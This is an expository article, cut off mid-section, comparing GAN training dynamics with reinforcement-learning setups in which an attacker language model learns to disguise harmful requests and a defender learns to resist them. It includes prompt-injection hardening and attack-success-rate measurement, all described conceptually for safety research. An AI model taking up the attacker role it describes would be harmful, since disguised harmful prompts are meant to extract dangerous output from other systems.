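# GAN Training Dynamics as an Analogy for Attacker-Defender Training of Language Models

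## The two kinds of training being compared

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, most often images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. GANs soon produced sharper images than older methods, as the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Padala and Gujar, 2018) noted, but they also gained a reputation for being difficult to train. The two networks can circle around a solution without reaching it, or fail to converge at all. The generator may also make only a few of the kinds of image it should, a fault called mode collapse. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have since become the basis of many text-to-image systems, as *Image Generation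 Models* (Shirvani, 2026) recounts, but the theory developed around GAN training remains.

Safety researchers now train language models in a way that looks similar. An attacker model writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, a defender model answers them, and both learn from the result. The aim is a defender that withstands attacks nobody thought to put in a dataset. *ACEA* (2026), a paper on a testing arena for attackers and defenders, names five methods that update both sides by reinforcement learning. The practice has also reached commercial models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions placed in text that a model reads. If this training behaves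 like GAN training, researchers already know a good deal about how it will go wrong and what might help.

### How a GAN learns

GAN training starts from a collection of real samples, such as photographs of faces. These follow an unknown probability distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, under which most arrangements of pixels are extremely unlikely. The generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers, drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, into an image $G(z)$. Because $z$ is random, the generated images also follow a distribution, $p_g$, although there is no explicit formula for the probability of a particular image under it. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real collection.

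One formula ties the two together:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The value $V$ is never above zero, and it is close to zero when the discriminator gives real images a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0. If the discriminator returns ½ for every image, $V = \log \tfrac12 + \log \tfrac12 = -\log 4$, about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

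In practice, training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. The algorithm draws a batch of random vectors and a batch of real images and moves the discriminator a small step uphill on $V$. After $k$ such steps, it draws new random vectors and moves the generator one step downhill. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$ because it required the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, would lead to overfitting. Too little discriminator training is also a problem, because a generator trained for long against an outdated discriminator can map many random vectors to the same image.

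The generator has no direct access to real images and learns only from the derivative of the discriminator's score with respect to the generated image. This derivative gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the image score as more real. The chain rule then gives the corresponding changes to the generator's weights. This requires the whole path from the weights to the score to be differentiable, which it is for images.

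The signal can still be very weak early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty. If it gives an image a probability of 0.01, the slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to its raw score, the number it computes before converting to a probability, is only 0.01 in size. The slope of $\log D$ is 0.99. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same resting point and a much stronger early gradient. With this change the two players' objectives no longer sum to zero, so the GAN that people usually train differs slightly from the game in the formula.

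The ideal end point comes out of a short calculation. Hold the generator fixed and look at a single image $x$. The discriminator's best output there is the one that maximises $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D + p_g(x)\log(1-D)$, which is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

For instance, where real images are three times as common as generated ones, the best output is ¾. Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. At that point the discriminator returns ½ everywhere and $V$ equals $-\log 4$.

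This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. No discriminator does better against a perfect generator than one that always returns ½, and every generator does equally well against that discriminator.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the process converges if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and each update improves $p_g$ itself. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights rather than the distribution $p_g$ directly, the networks have a limited number of parameters, and the discriminator gets only a step or so at a time. Padala and Gujar point out that the proof also doesn't estimate how much capacity is needed or guarantee convergence in a finite number of steps. The existence of an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that training will find it. Even in a toy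 GAN with one parameter per player, gradient steps can circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

### How an attacker and a defender learn

A round of attacker-defender training begins with a seed request from a dataset. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of a harmful seed, which asks for a program that deletes government files, and a benign one, which asks for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed into a prompt $x$ that disguises its intent without changing it. The defender reads $x$, usually without seeing the seed, and writes an answer $y$. A judge, typically another language model or a trained classifier, then scores the exchange. Most systems use a fixed judge, which is not updated during the run.

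The rewards pull in opposite directions. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use a judge score $\mathcal{A}$ between 0 and 1 for how far the answer fulfils the harmful request. The attacker's reward rises with $\mathcal{A}$, and the defender receives $1-\mathcal{A}$. On benign requests the defender earns its reward for being helpful, because otherwise refusing everything would be a winning strategy. Liu and colleagues write the core of the game as

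$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ r(x,y) \right]$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ are the attacker and defender and $r$ is a safety score between −1 and 1. On paper this looks very much like the GAN formula. Other teams drop the zero-sum form. Wallace and colleagues call their rewards "typically asymmetric", since they check separately whether the attack worked and whether the defender finished its original task. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, avoid exact opposition because an attacker could then win simply by making the defender produce gibberish.

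The judge's score cannot reach the attacker by the route that a GAN uses. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word cannot become slightly more like another word, so the score has no derivative with respect to the sampled text. Reinforcement learning gets around this with a policy gradient, which learns from sampled outputs and their scores:

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x) \right]$$

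Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $R(x)$ is the reward. Training samples some attacks, scores them, and makes each one more likely in proportion to its score. The right-hand side requires the derivative of only the model's own probabilities, so the judge can be a black box that returns a number.

Raw scores are noisy, so most methods compare samples with each other. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws a group of outputs for the same request, subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses groups of 16 and scores a successful attack 1 and a failure 0. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success counts for about +1.73 and each failure for about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. DPO (direct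 preference optimisation) instead learns from pairs of outputs in which a judge has preferred one to the other. Paulus and colleagues chose preference pairs because, they argue, language models are better at picking the better of two answers than at giving an answer a calibrated score.

Left to the reward alone, either model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Nearly all of these methods therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which charges a model for moving away from a frozen reference copy. The training objective becomes

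$$R(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. An output that the trained model produces a hundred times as often as the reference model costs about $4.6\beta$. Paulus and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps both players within the comparatively small space of human-readable text, which makes the problem more tractable.

After the update, the cycle repeats. Some teams freeze one model while the other learns, and swap the roles every few steps; others update both models in every iteration.

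Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their zero-sum game, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but useless. A defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium cannot be below zero. If some prompt still drew a negative score, the attacker would gain by sending only that prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means that the judge rates the answer as safe, and the judge may be wrong. The theorem also applies only to the game without a KL penalty on the attacker. With that penalty, the attacker may lose more than it gains by sending only a single unusual prompt, so the proof no longer holds. Liu and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice, and they present the theorem as a reason for training both sides together.

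The usual measure of progress is the attack success rate, the share of attack prompts that a scorer counts as having elicited a harmful answer. Definitions vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the harmful objectives for which the target model produces a harmful response, while Wallace and colleagues count the test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. *Active Attacks* (2025) instead reports a defence rate, using a classifier probability of 0.5 as the threshold. The rate also depends heavily on the number of tries. An attack that works one time in ten, with independent tries, succeeds at least once in eight tries about 57% of the time, so Tava reports success on the first attempt separately from success on any of eight. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions people draw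 from comparing them. Comparing rates across papers requires checking the number of tries, the prompts and the scorer.

The parts of the two kinds of training line up as follows.

| | GAN | Attacker-defender training |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Generator and discriminator | Attacker and defender, both language models |
| Score | The discriminator's own estimate that a sample is real | A score or preference from a judge, usually fixed, that is not one of the players |
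| What anchors the game | A collection of real samples | The judge's criteria, the seed requests and a frozen reference model |
| How the learning signal travels | Derivatives pass through the discriminator into the generator | Each model samples text, receives a score and adjusts the probability of what it wrote |
| Ideal end point | The generator reproduces the data and the discriminator returns ½ everywhere | The defender answers every prompt safely and still helps with benign requests |

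### What the comparison can claim

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their attacker and defender are "coupled via A with opposing signs, analogous to the generator-discriminator dynamic in GANs". Taken literally, this means only that the same number enters both rewards, with a plus sign in one and a minus sign in the other. Readers can also take it to mean that the two games have the same structure, that they fail in the same way, or that the same fixes work, but these are separate claims and each needs its own test.

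For the two kinds of training to have the same structure, every part of a GAN must have a counterpart in attacker-defender training that does the same job. One similarity is that in both, the players' objectives have opposite signs. The discriminator is harder to match because it is both a player and the scorer, and in most attacker-defender systems no single model has both roles.

Whether the two kinds of training fail in the same way has to be settled by experiment, and the early reports differ. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attacker settle on a narrow set of framings, which resembles mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues describe their training as healthy and stable. Similar failures may also have different causes. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker narrowed to a few themes when it trained against a defender that never changed, so the narrowing could not have come from two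 models adapting to each other.

Whether a GAN fix carries over depends on what it acts on. A gradient penalty, one of the standard fixes, penalizes the slope of the discriminator, and a frozen judge that scores text has no such slope in training. An optimistic update uses a player's previous gradient to anticipate the next one, so it needs only that each player have a gradient, whatever its source. One fix could therefore carry over while another does not, even if the two games go wrong for the same reason.

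## Why gradient steps in a two-player game circle instead of settling

The circling of a one-parameter GAN already appears in a game simple enough to work through by hand. One player controls a number $x$, the other controls a number $y$, and the value of the game is

$$f(x,y) = xy$$

The first player changes $x$ to lower the value, and the second changes $y$ to raise it. The only Nash equilibrium is the origin, where neither player can gain by moving alone because the value is zero whenever $x$ or $y$ is zero. Anywhere else, at least one player can gain. If $y$ is positive, for instance, the first player can lower the value without limit by decreasing $x$.

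### Steps that spiral outward or go round in a loop

The slope of $f$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and its slope with respect to $y$ is $x$. If both players take a gradient step at the same moment, with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Starting from $(1,1)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the pair moves to $(0.9, 1.1)$ and then to $(0.79, 1.19)$. The squared distance from the origin rises by 1 percent each time, from 2 to 2.02 to 2.0402. *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* (de Montbrun and Renault, 2022) gives the general rule that every simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by $1+\eta^2$. After 100 steps, the squared distance is about 2.70 times its starting value and the distance is about 1.64 times its starting value. The pair has then gone around the origin about one and a half times in a widening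 spiral.

At the point $(x,y)$ the players move in the direction $(-y,x)$, at right angles to the line from the origin, so each step ends outside the circle it started on. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but the distance from the origin stays constant only in the limit of infinitely small steps. A full turn takes about $2\pi/\eta$ steps and multiplies the distance by roughly $e^{\pi\eta}$, an increase of 37 percent at $\eta = 0.1$ and 3 percent at $\eta = 0.01$. Liang and Stokes (2019), in *Interaction Matters*, find the same behaviour in larger versions of the game, where $x$ and $y$ are lists of numbers coupled by an invertible matrix.

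Players can also take turns, as the two networks do in Goodfellow and colleagues' algorithm and as some attackers and defenders do. The second player then responds to the first player's new position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$$

From $(1,1)$ the pair now moves to $(0.9, 1.09)$. Substituting the update into $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ shows that this quantity never changes. With $\eta = 0.1$ it stays at its starting value of 1.9, which keeps the pair on an ellipse between about 1.35 and 1.41 from the origin. Taking turns removes the outward drift but brings the players no closer to the solution, so the last iterate is wherever on the ellipse the pair is when training stops.

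### What the eigenvalues of the Jacobian mean

The same analysis works near an equilibrium of any smooth game. Suppose one player's parameters $\theta$ lower a value $L(\theta,\psi)$ and the other's parameters $\psi$ raise it. The gradient vector field gives, for each pair of settings, the direction in which both players move when each follows its own gradient:

$$v = \left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi}\right)$$

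For $f = xy$ this is the direction $(-y, x)$. At an equilibrium the field is zero. Close to it, the field is approximately a matrix $J$ times the displacement from the equilibrium. This matrix, the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every component of $v$ with respect to every parameter. For $f = xy$,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $J$ describe the motion. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ by which the matrix multiplies a particular direction. If the matrix turns directions, eigenvalues come in complex pairs $\lambda = a \pm bi$. With infinitely small steps, the distance from the equilibrium in the corresponding directions changes as $e^{at}$, while the players turn around the equilibrium at $b$ radians per unit of time. The players approach the equilibrium if $a$ is negative and move away if it is positive. If $a$ is exactly zero, smaller terms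 that the approximation leaves out determine whether the players slowly approach, slowly leave or keep circling. The eigenvalues for $xy$ are $\pm i$, which is pure rotation.

Ordinary training, with one loss for all the parameters, cannot produce this pattern. Its Jacobian consists of the second derivatives of that loss, so it is symmetric and has only real eigenvalues.

Training uses finite steps, and these make rotation more costly. One simultaneous step multiplies the displacement by $1 + \eta\lambda$, whose squared size is $(1+\eta a)^2 + \eta^2 b^2$. This is below 1 only if

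$$\eta < \frac{2|a|}{a^2+b^2}$$

and $a$ is negative. Strong rotation with weak attraction therefore forces the learning rate down, even where the equilibrium is stable. Liang and Stokes work out the cost for $L = \tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 + cxy$, where each player has a reason of its own to return to zero and $c$ sets the strength of the coupling. The eigenvalues are $-1 \pm ci$. However well one chooses the step size, at least $c^2/(1+c^2)$ of the squared distance remains after each step. At $c = 3$ that is 90 percent, and cutting the distance tenfold takes about 44 steps. At $c = 10$ it takes about 463. With no coupling at all, a step size of 1 reaches the solution in a single step.

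### A GAN with two parameters

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, built a GAN that behaves like $xy$. All the real data sit at the single point 0. The generator always outputs the number $\theta$, so it is perfect when $\theta = 0$. The discriminator gives a sample $x$ the raw score $\psi x$, a straight line through the origin with slope $\psi$. Under their sign convention a high score marks a sample as generated. They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on one point. Its objective is

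$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$$

where $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN. With the simpler choice $f(t) = t$, the objective is exactly the product $\psi\theta$.

In this case, a straight-line discriminator is as powerful as any function. When $\psi$ takes its best value, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated data, up to constants, just as in the theory of the full GAN. The failure that follows is therefore not caused by too little capacity.

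The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, with the generator on the data and the discriminator flat. The Jacobian there has the eigenvalues $\pm i f'(0)$, or $\pm i/2$ for the original GAN. Since their real part is zero, the eigenvalues alone leave open whether training might still converge very slowly. A conserved quantity rules this out for infinitely small steps. The two parameters move according to

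$$\dot\theta = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

so the rate of change of $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ is $-2\theta\psi f'(\psi\theta) + 2\psi\theta f'(\psi\theta) = 0$. The distance from the equilibrium never changes, and the two networks travel round a circle for as long as training lasts.

When both networks update simultaneously with learning rate $h$, Mescheder and colleagues prove that the distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the starting point or the value of $h$. Alternating updates do better, but in simulations they went round in stable cycles with no sign of convergence. Suppose the generator takes $n_g$ steps and then the discriminator takes $n_d$. As long as $h f'(0)\sqrt{n_g n_d}$ is at most 2, both eigenvalues of the full update have size exactly 1, so to a first approximation the networks move neither toward the equilibrium nor away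 from it. Above 2, at least one eigenvalue has size greater than 1 and the equilibrium becomes unstable. Extra discriminator steps therefore don't pull the networks toward the equilibrium, and they lower the learning rate at which instability begins. Setting different learning rates for the two networks, which other researchers had proposed as a remedy, did not help either.

The generator starts at $\theta = 1$ and the discriminator starts flat. Because the generated point is to the right of the data, the discriminator improves by tilting, and its slope keeps increasing as long as $\theta$ is positive. The tilt moves the generator left, faster and faster. The slope stops increasing only when $\theta$ reaches 0, the correct answer, so the discriminator is steepest just as the generator arrives there. The generator overshoots, the discriminator begins to tilt back, and the same sequence repeats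 on the other side.

The discriminator also gets no gradient toward becoming flat once the generator matches the data. At $\theta = 0$ the objective equals $2f(0)$ for every slope, so a tilted discriminator stays tilted, and its slope moves the generator off the data again. Gradient penalties address this by penalizing the discriminator's slope, which pushes it toward flat.

Mescheder and colleagues found that the Dirac-GAN does converge with the usual generator loss, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$, but only in the limit of infinitely small steps and extremely slowly. For the original GAN's choice of $f$, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls at a rate of about $(\theta\psi)^2$ near the equilibrium, so the rate shrinks with the fourth power of the distance. Each halving of the distance takes about four times as long as the one before.

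### Why some GANs do settle

A year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) published a result that seems to contradict it. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* proves that, under certain conditions, GAN training that starts close enough to a good equilibrium converges to it exponentially fast. This was not obvious, because the standard guarantee for gradient steps requires the objective to be convex (roughly bowl-shaped) in the parameters of the player who minimises it. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a GAN with a linear generator and a linear discriminator can violate this condition arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

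The theorem requires the generator to match the data and the discriminator's raw score to be zero on the data, although another version allows an imperfect generator. The function $f$ must curve downward at zero. A further technical condition on curvature allows for a whole family of equivalent equilibria. Finally, every generator close to the equilibrium must have the same support as the real data, meaning that it produces samples in exactly the region the data occupy.

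With one parameter per network, the discriminator's first, the Jacobian at such an equilibrium has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -q & p \\ -p & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-q \pm \sqrt{q^2 - 4p^2}}{2}$$

The lower right entry is zero because every generator scores the same against a flat discriminator, so the generator's own displacement doesn't pull it back toward equilibrium. The curvature of the discriminator's objective determines $q$, which damps the discriminator's motion. If $q$ is positive and $p$ is not zero, both eigenvalues have negative real parts and both networks settle, because the coupling $p$ extends the damping to the generator.

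The friction is $q = -2f''(0)$ times the average of $(\partial D/\partial\psi)^2$ over the real data. In the Dirac-GAN, $\partial D/\partial\psi = x$ and every real sample has $x = 0$, so the friction is zero and only rotation remains. The support condition also fails, because a generator at $\theta = 0.01$ produces no samples where the data are. The two results are therefore compatible, and they differ in whether real and generated samples overlap.

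Real image data are between these cases, probably close to the bad one. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ around 0, and the generator produces the same curve centred on $\theta$. For the original GAN, the friction is then $q = \sigma^2/2$ and the coupling is $p = \tfrac12$. With $\sigma = 1$ and the best step size, simultaneous steps near the equilibrium cut the distance to it tenfold in about 16 steps. With $\sigma = 0.1$, they need about 184,000. Mescheder and colleagues make this point about natural images, which researchers believe occupy a thin, low-dimensional region of the space of possible images. Even if such data meet Nagarajan and Kolter's condition, the eigenvalues are so close to the imaginary axis that convergence is impractically slow.

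The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant, also lacks friction, but for a different reason. It uses $f(t) = t$ and limits how steep the discriminator may be. Because $f$ is linear, $f''(0) = 0$, so $q = 0$ whatever the data. Nagarajan and Kolter give an example with data spread evenly between −1 and 1, a generator $G(z) = az$ and a discriminator $D(x) = wx^2$. There, the original GAN converges to the equilibrium, while the Wasserstein GAN orbits it.

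### Separating attraction from rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, turn the distinction between friction and rotation into a general method. Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part, which is unchanged when its rows and columns swap places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. They apply this to the matrix of second derivatives of the players' losses, which is the Jacobian above with its sign reversed. For $\tfrac12 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 + cxy$,

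$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ -c & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + c\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where the symmetric part draws both players to the origin and the antisymmetric part turns them around it.

If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, all the players are in effect descending one shared function. Game theorists call this a potential game, and gradient descent behaves in it as it does in ordinary training. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations for mechanical systems that conserve energy. In such a game, half the squared length of the joint gradient stays constant. For $xy$ this quantity is $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, so the players move in a circle around the origin. Most games have both parts, and the mixture causes most of the difficulty.

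Their examples also show that rotation comes from the way each player's gradient depends on the other player's position, not from opposed objectives. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $x^2+y^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to minimise $-(x^2+y^2)$. The game is zero-sum, but each player's gradient depends only on its own variable, so there is no rotation. The first player settles at 0 and the second diverges to infinity. By contrast, the losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$ don't sum to zero in general, yet gradient play circles the point $(a,b)$ indefinitely. Dropping the zero-sum form in attacker-defender training therefore does not rule out circling.

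Balduzzi and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if the symmetric part does not push outward in any direction. They prove that every such point is a local Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by making a small change alone. Their definition excludes points where the symmetric part pulls inward in some directions and pushes outward in others, but measurements suggest that trained GANs often end up at such points.

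### What trained GANs do

Results from a two-parameter model may not carry over to trained GANs, which have millions of parameters. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether rotation occurs in practice. They trained GANs on a mixture of two one-dimensional bell curves, on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For each dataset, they used both the original GAN with the stronger generator loss and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty.

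The paper's main tool is the angle between the gradient field and a straight line through parameter space from the initial weights to the best weights of the run. If the end point only attracts, the field points along the line, and the cosine of the angle switches sign abruptly as the line passes the end point. If the players only rotate, the field is at right angles to the line almost everywhere, and the cosine is near zero except for a bump close to the end point. The bump appeared for every loss and dataset, and the sign switch also appeared on the image data, so attraction and rotation were both present. The Jacobian's eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which confirmed the rotation. On the bell curves, plain gradient descent didn't settle, but the extra-gradient method, which looks one step ahead to counter rotation, did.

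The paper then examined each network with the other held fixed. At a local Nash equilibrium the generator's loss should have no downhill direction, but in every case it had one. The generator was therefore at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For the original GAN on CIFAR10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too. The generated images were still good by the usual measures.

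The evidence against a Nash equilibrium is stronger than the evidence for stability. Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues, because computing all of them takes too much computation. One clearly negative eigenvalue of the Hessian of the generator's loss rules out a local Nash equilibrium. But stability requires every eigenvalue of the Jacobian to have the right sign, and a small one with the wrong sign could have gone unnoticed. Some runs did have eigenvalues with the wrong sign, and their images were about as good as those from the other runs.

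It may seem odd that training can rest at a point where the generator could still lower its loss. Berard and colleagues explain it with a game in which the generator controls two numbers and the discriminator controls one. At the resting point, with the discriminator held still, the generator's loss is

$$(\theta_2 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12(\theta_1 - 1)^2$$

so the generator gains by moving $\theta_1$ in either direction. As soon as it moves, the discriminator responds and rotates the surface, and the downhill direction becomes an uphill one. In the sign convention used above, the eigenvalues of the joint system are about $-0.18$ and $-0.41 \pm 3.27i$, all with negative real parts, so both players return to the resting point. Their comparison is with a ball on a saddle that spins fast enough to keep the ball from rolling off.

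Another experiment, in Farnia and Ozdaglar's *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020), shows this dependence on the other player. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on MNIST and on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. After 200,000 generator steps, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator's objective could not have fallen any further, and the images should not have got worse. In all six runs, the objective fell rapidly and the images lost all their quality.

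This test cannot distinguish a stable point that isn't a Nash equilibrium from a pair of players that are still circling. In the game $xy$, freezing $y$ anywhere except at zero also lets the first player lower the value without limit. The small gradients that Berard and colleagues measured at the end of their runs favour the stable point, but those runs used different GANs and, for the main results, a different optimiser. In both experiments, the final discriminator is useful only while it keeps updating, because the generator can exploit it once it is frozen.

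Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium in Goodfellow and colleagues' theory exists because the generator can copy the data exactly, but in practice engineers often restrict the generator's weights to keep training stable. Suppose the data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 2, and the generator can produce a bell curve with any centre but a standard deviation of at most 1. In a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN, the best generator is centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. The real data are more spread out than its output, so the best discriminator against it gives "real" scores that rise in proportion to $|x|$. The generator can then get higher scores by moving its curve away from 0, so this pair is not an equilibrium. No other pair is one either, because in a zero-sum game an equilibrium generator must also be the best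 generator.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the direction of the mismatch. If the data have a standard deviation of ½ and the generator's cannot go below 1, the best discriminator gives higher scores closer to 0. The generator then has no incentive to move, so an equilibrium exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar prove this case too, so restricting the generator does not always remove the equilibrium. Their theorem covers simple generators and bell-shaped data, and it doesn't establish how often large image GANs lack an equilibrium.

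They propose a weaker standard, the proximal equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium tests whether the generator can gain while the discriminator stands still. A proximal equilibrium lets the discriminator readjust first, at a cost that grows with the square of how far it moves:

$$V^{\text{prox}}(G,D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G,\tilde D) - \|\tilde D - D\|^2$$

They prove that for Wasserstein GANs the best generator is part of such an equilibrium, even where no Nash equilibrium exists. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes a range of these equilibria, set by how heavily the discriminator is penalized for moving. As the penalty becomes very high, the discriminator can't respond and the definition becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. As it goes to zero, the discriminator can respond fully, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first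 and takes the other's best response into account. This fits the evidence from the frozen discriminators, because the trained generator is a good choice only against an opponent that can react.

### Attractors that solve nothing

Besides approaching a point or circling one, the players can be drawn into a loop that contains no solution, as *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows. The paper first proves that a wide range of methods, including simultaneous and alternating gradient steps, optimistic steps and extra-gradient steps, follow the same continuous flow in the long run if their step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The gradient vector field defines this flow. Any set that attracts the flow will therefore, with high probability, trap all of these methods if they start close to it with small enough steps. This is desirable when the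 attracting set is a solution.

In their first example it is not. They add a very small term to the game $xy$:

$$\Phi(x,y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac14 y^4\right)$$

The origin is still the only point where both gradients vanish, but it is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because when $x = 0$ the second player gains by moving $y$ away from zero. Under the gradient flow, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $\varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$. Averaged over a circle of radius $r$, this is $\varepsilon(r^2/2 - 3r^4/8)$, which is positive when $r^2$ is below 4/3 and negative above it. Players therefore drift outward if they start near the origin and inward if they start far away, and end up circling at a radius of about 1.15. In simulations with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the extra-gradient method, which solves $xy$, ended up on this loop too. Almost any small change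 to the game destroys the exact circles of $xy$, so success on $xy$ is weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

Their second example does have a good solution, near $(0.08, 0.4)$, which attracts players who start close enough. Two loops surround it, an inner one that repels players and an outer one that attracts them, so players who start outside the inner loop end up circling on the outer one. Hsieh and colleagues also tried methods that adapt their step sizes, including Adam, the standard optimiser for GANs, but these failed on both examples.

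The examples have only two parameters. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such loops occur in large-scale GAN training, and they do not claim that loops are the main cause of GAN failures. Berard and colleagues' runs suggest that at least some image GANs come close to a point where both gradients nearly vanish, which would not happen on a wide loop. However, they examined the weights that gave the best images in each run, so their results are weaker evidence about runs that went badly.

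## How a generator loses variety (mode collapse)

A generator can also collapse, making only a few of the kinds of image it should. This is called mode collapse because each kind appears as a separate peak, or mode, in the probability distribution of the real data. In a collection of handwritten digits, each of the ten digits is roughly one mode, so a generator that draws only 1s has collapsed. Mode dropping is a related fault in which particular kinds are missing even if the rest vary widely, as when a generator draws every digit except 7. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) calls the two faults technically distinct but uses the terms interchangeably.

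Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reports that complete collapse, in which every random vector gives the same output, is rare but partial collapse is common. A partly collapsed generator may use the same colours in all its images or show the same dog from different angles.

In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) distinguish two faults that are both called mode collapse. In one, the generator misses some modes of the data, and in the other, it turns very different random vectors into the same image. Either can occur without the other. For example, a generator that can draw only ten pictures, one for each digit, misses no digit, but its output is extremely repetitive.

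Loss of variety is also different from circling. Circling is a pattern in how the players' parameters move over time, while variety is the range of outputs the generator can produce at one moment. The Dirac-GAN circles without losing variety, because its data are a single point. Training can also settle on a collapsed generator instead of circling. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, cite a case in which different learning rates for the two networks led to this.

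### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

The usual GAN loss scores each generated image separately and then takes the average. If the discriminator stays fixed, the only part of the value that the generator can change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

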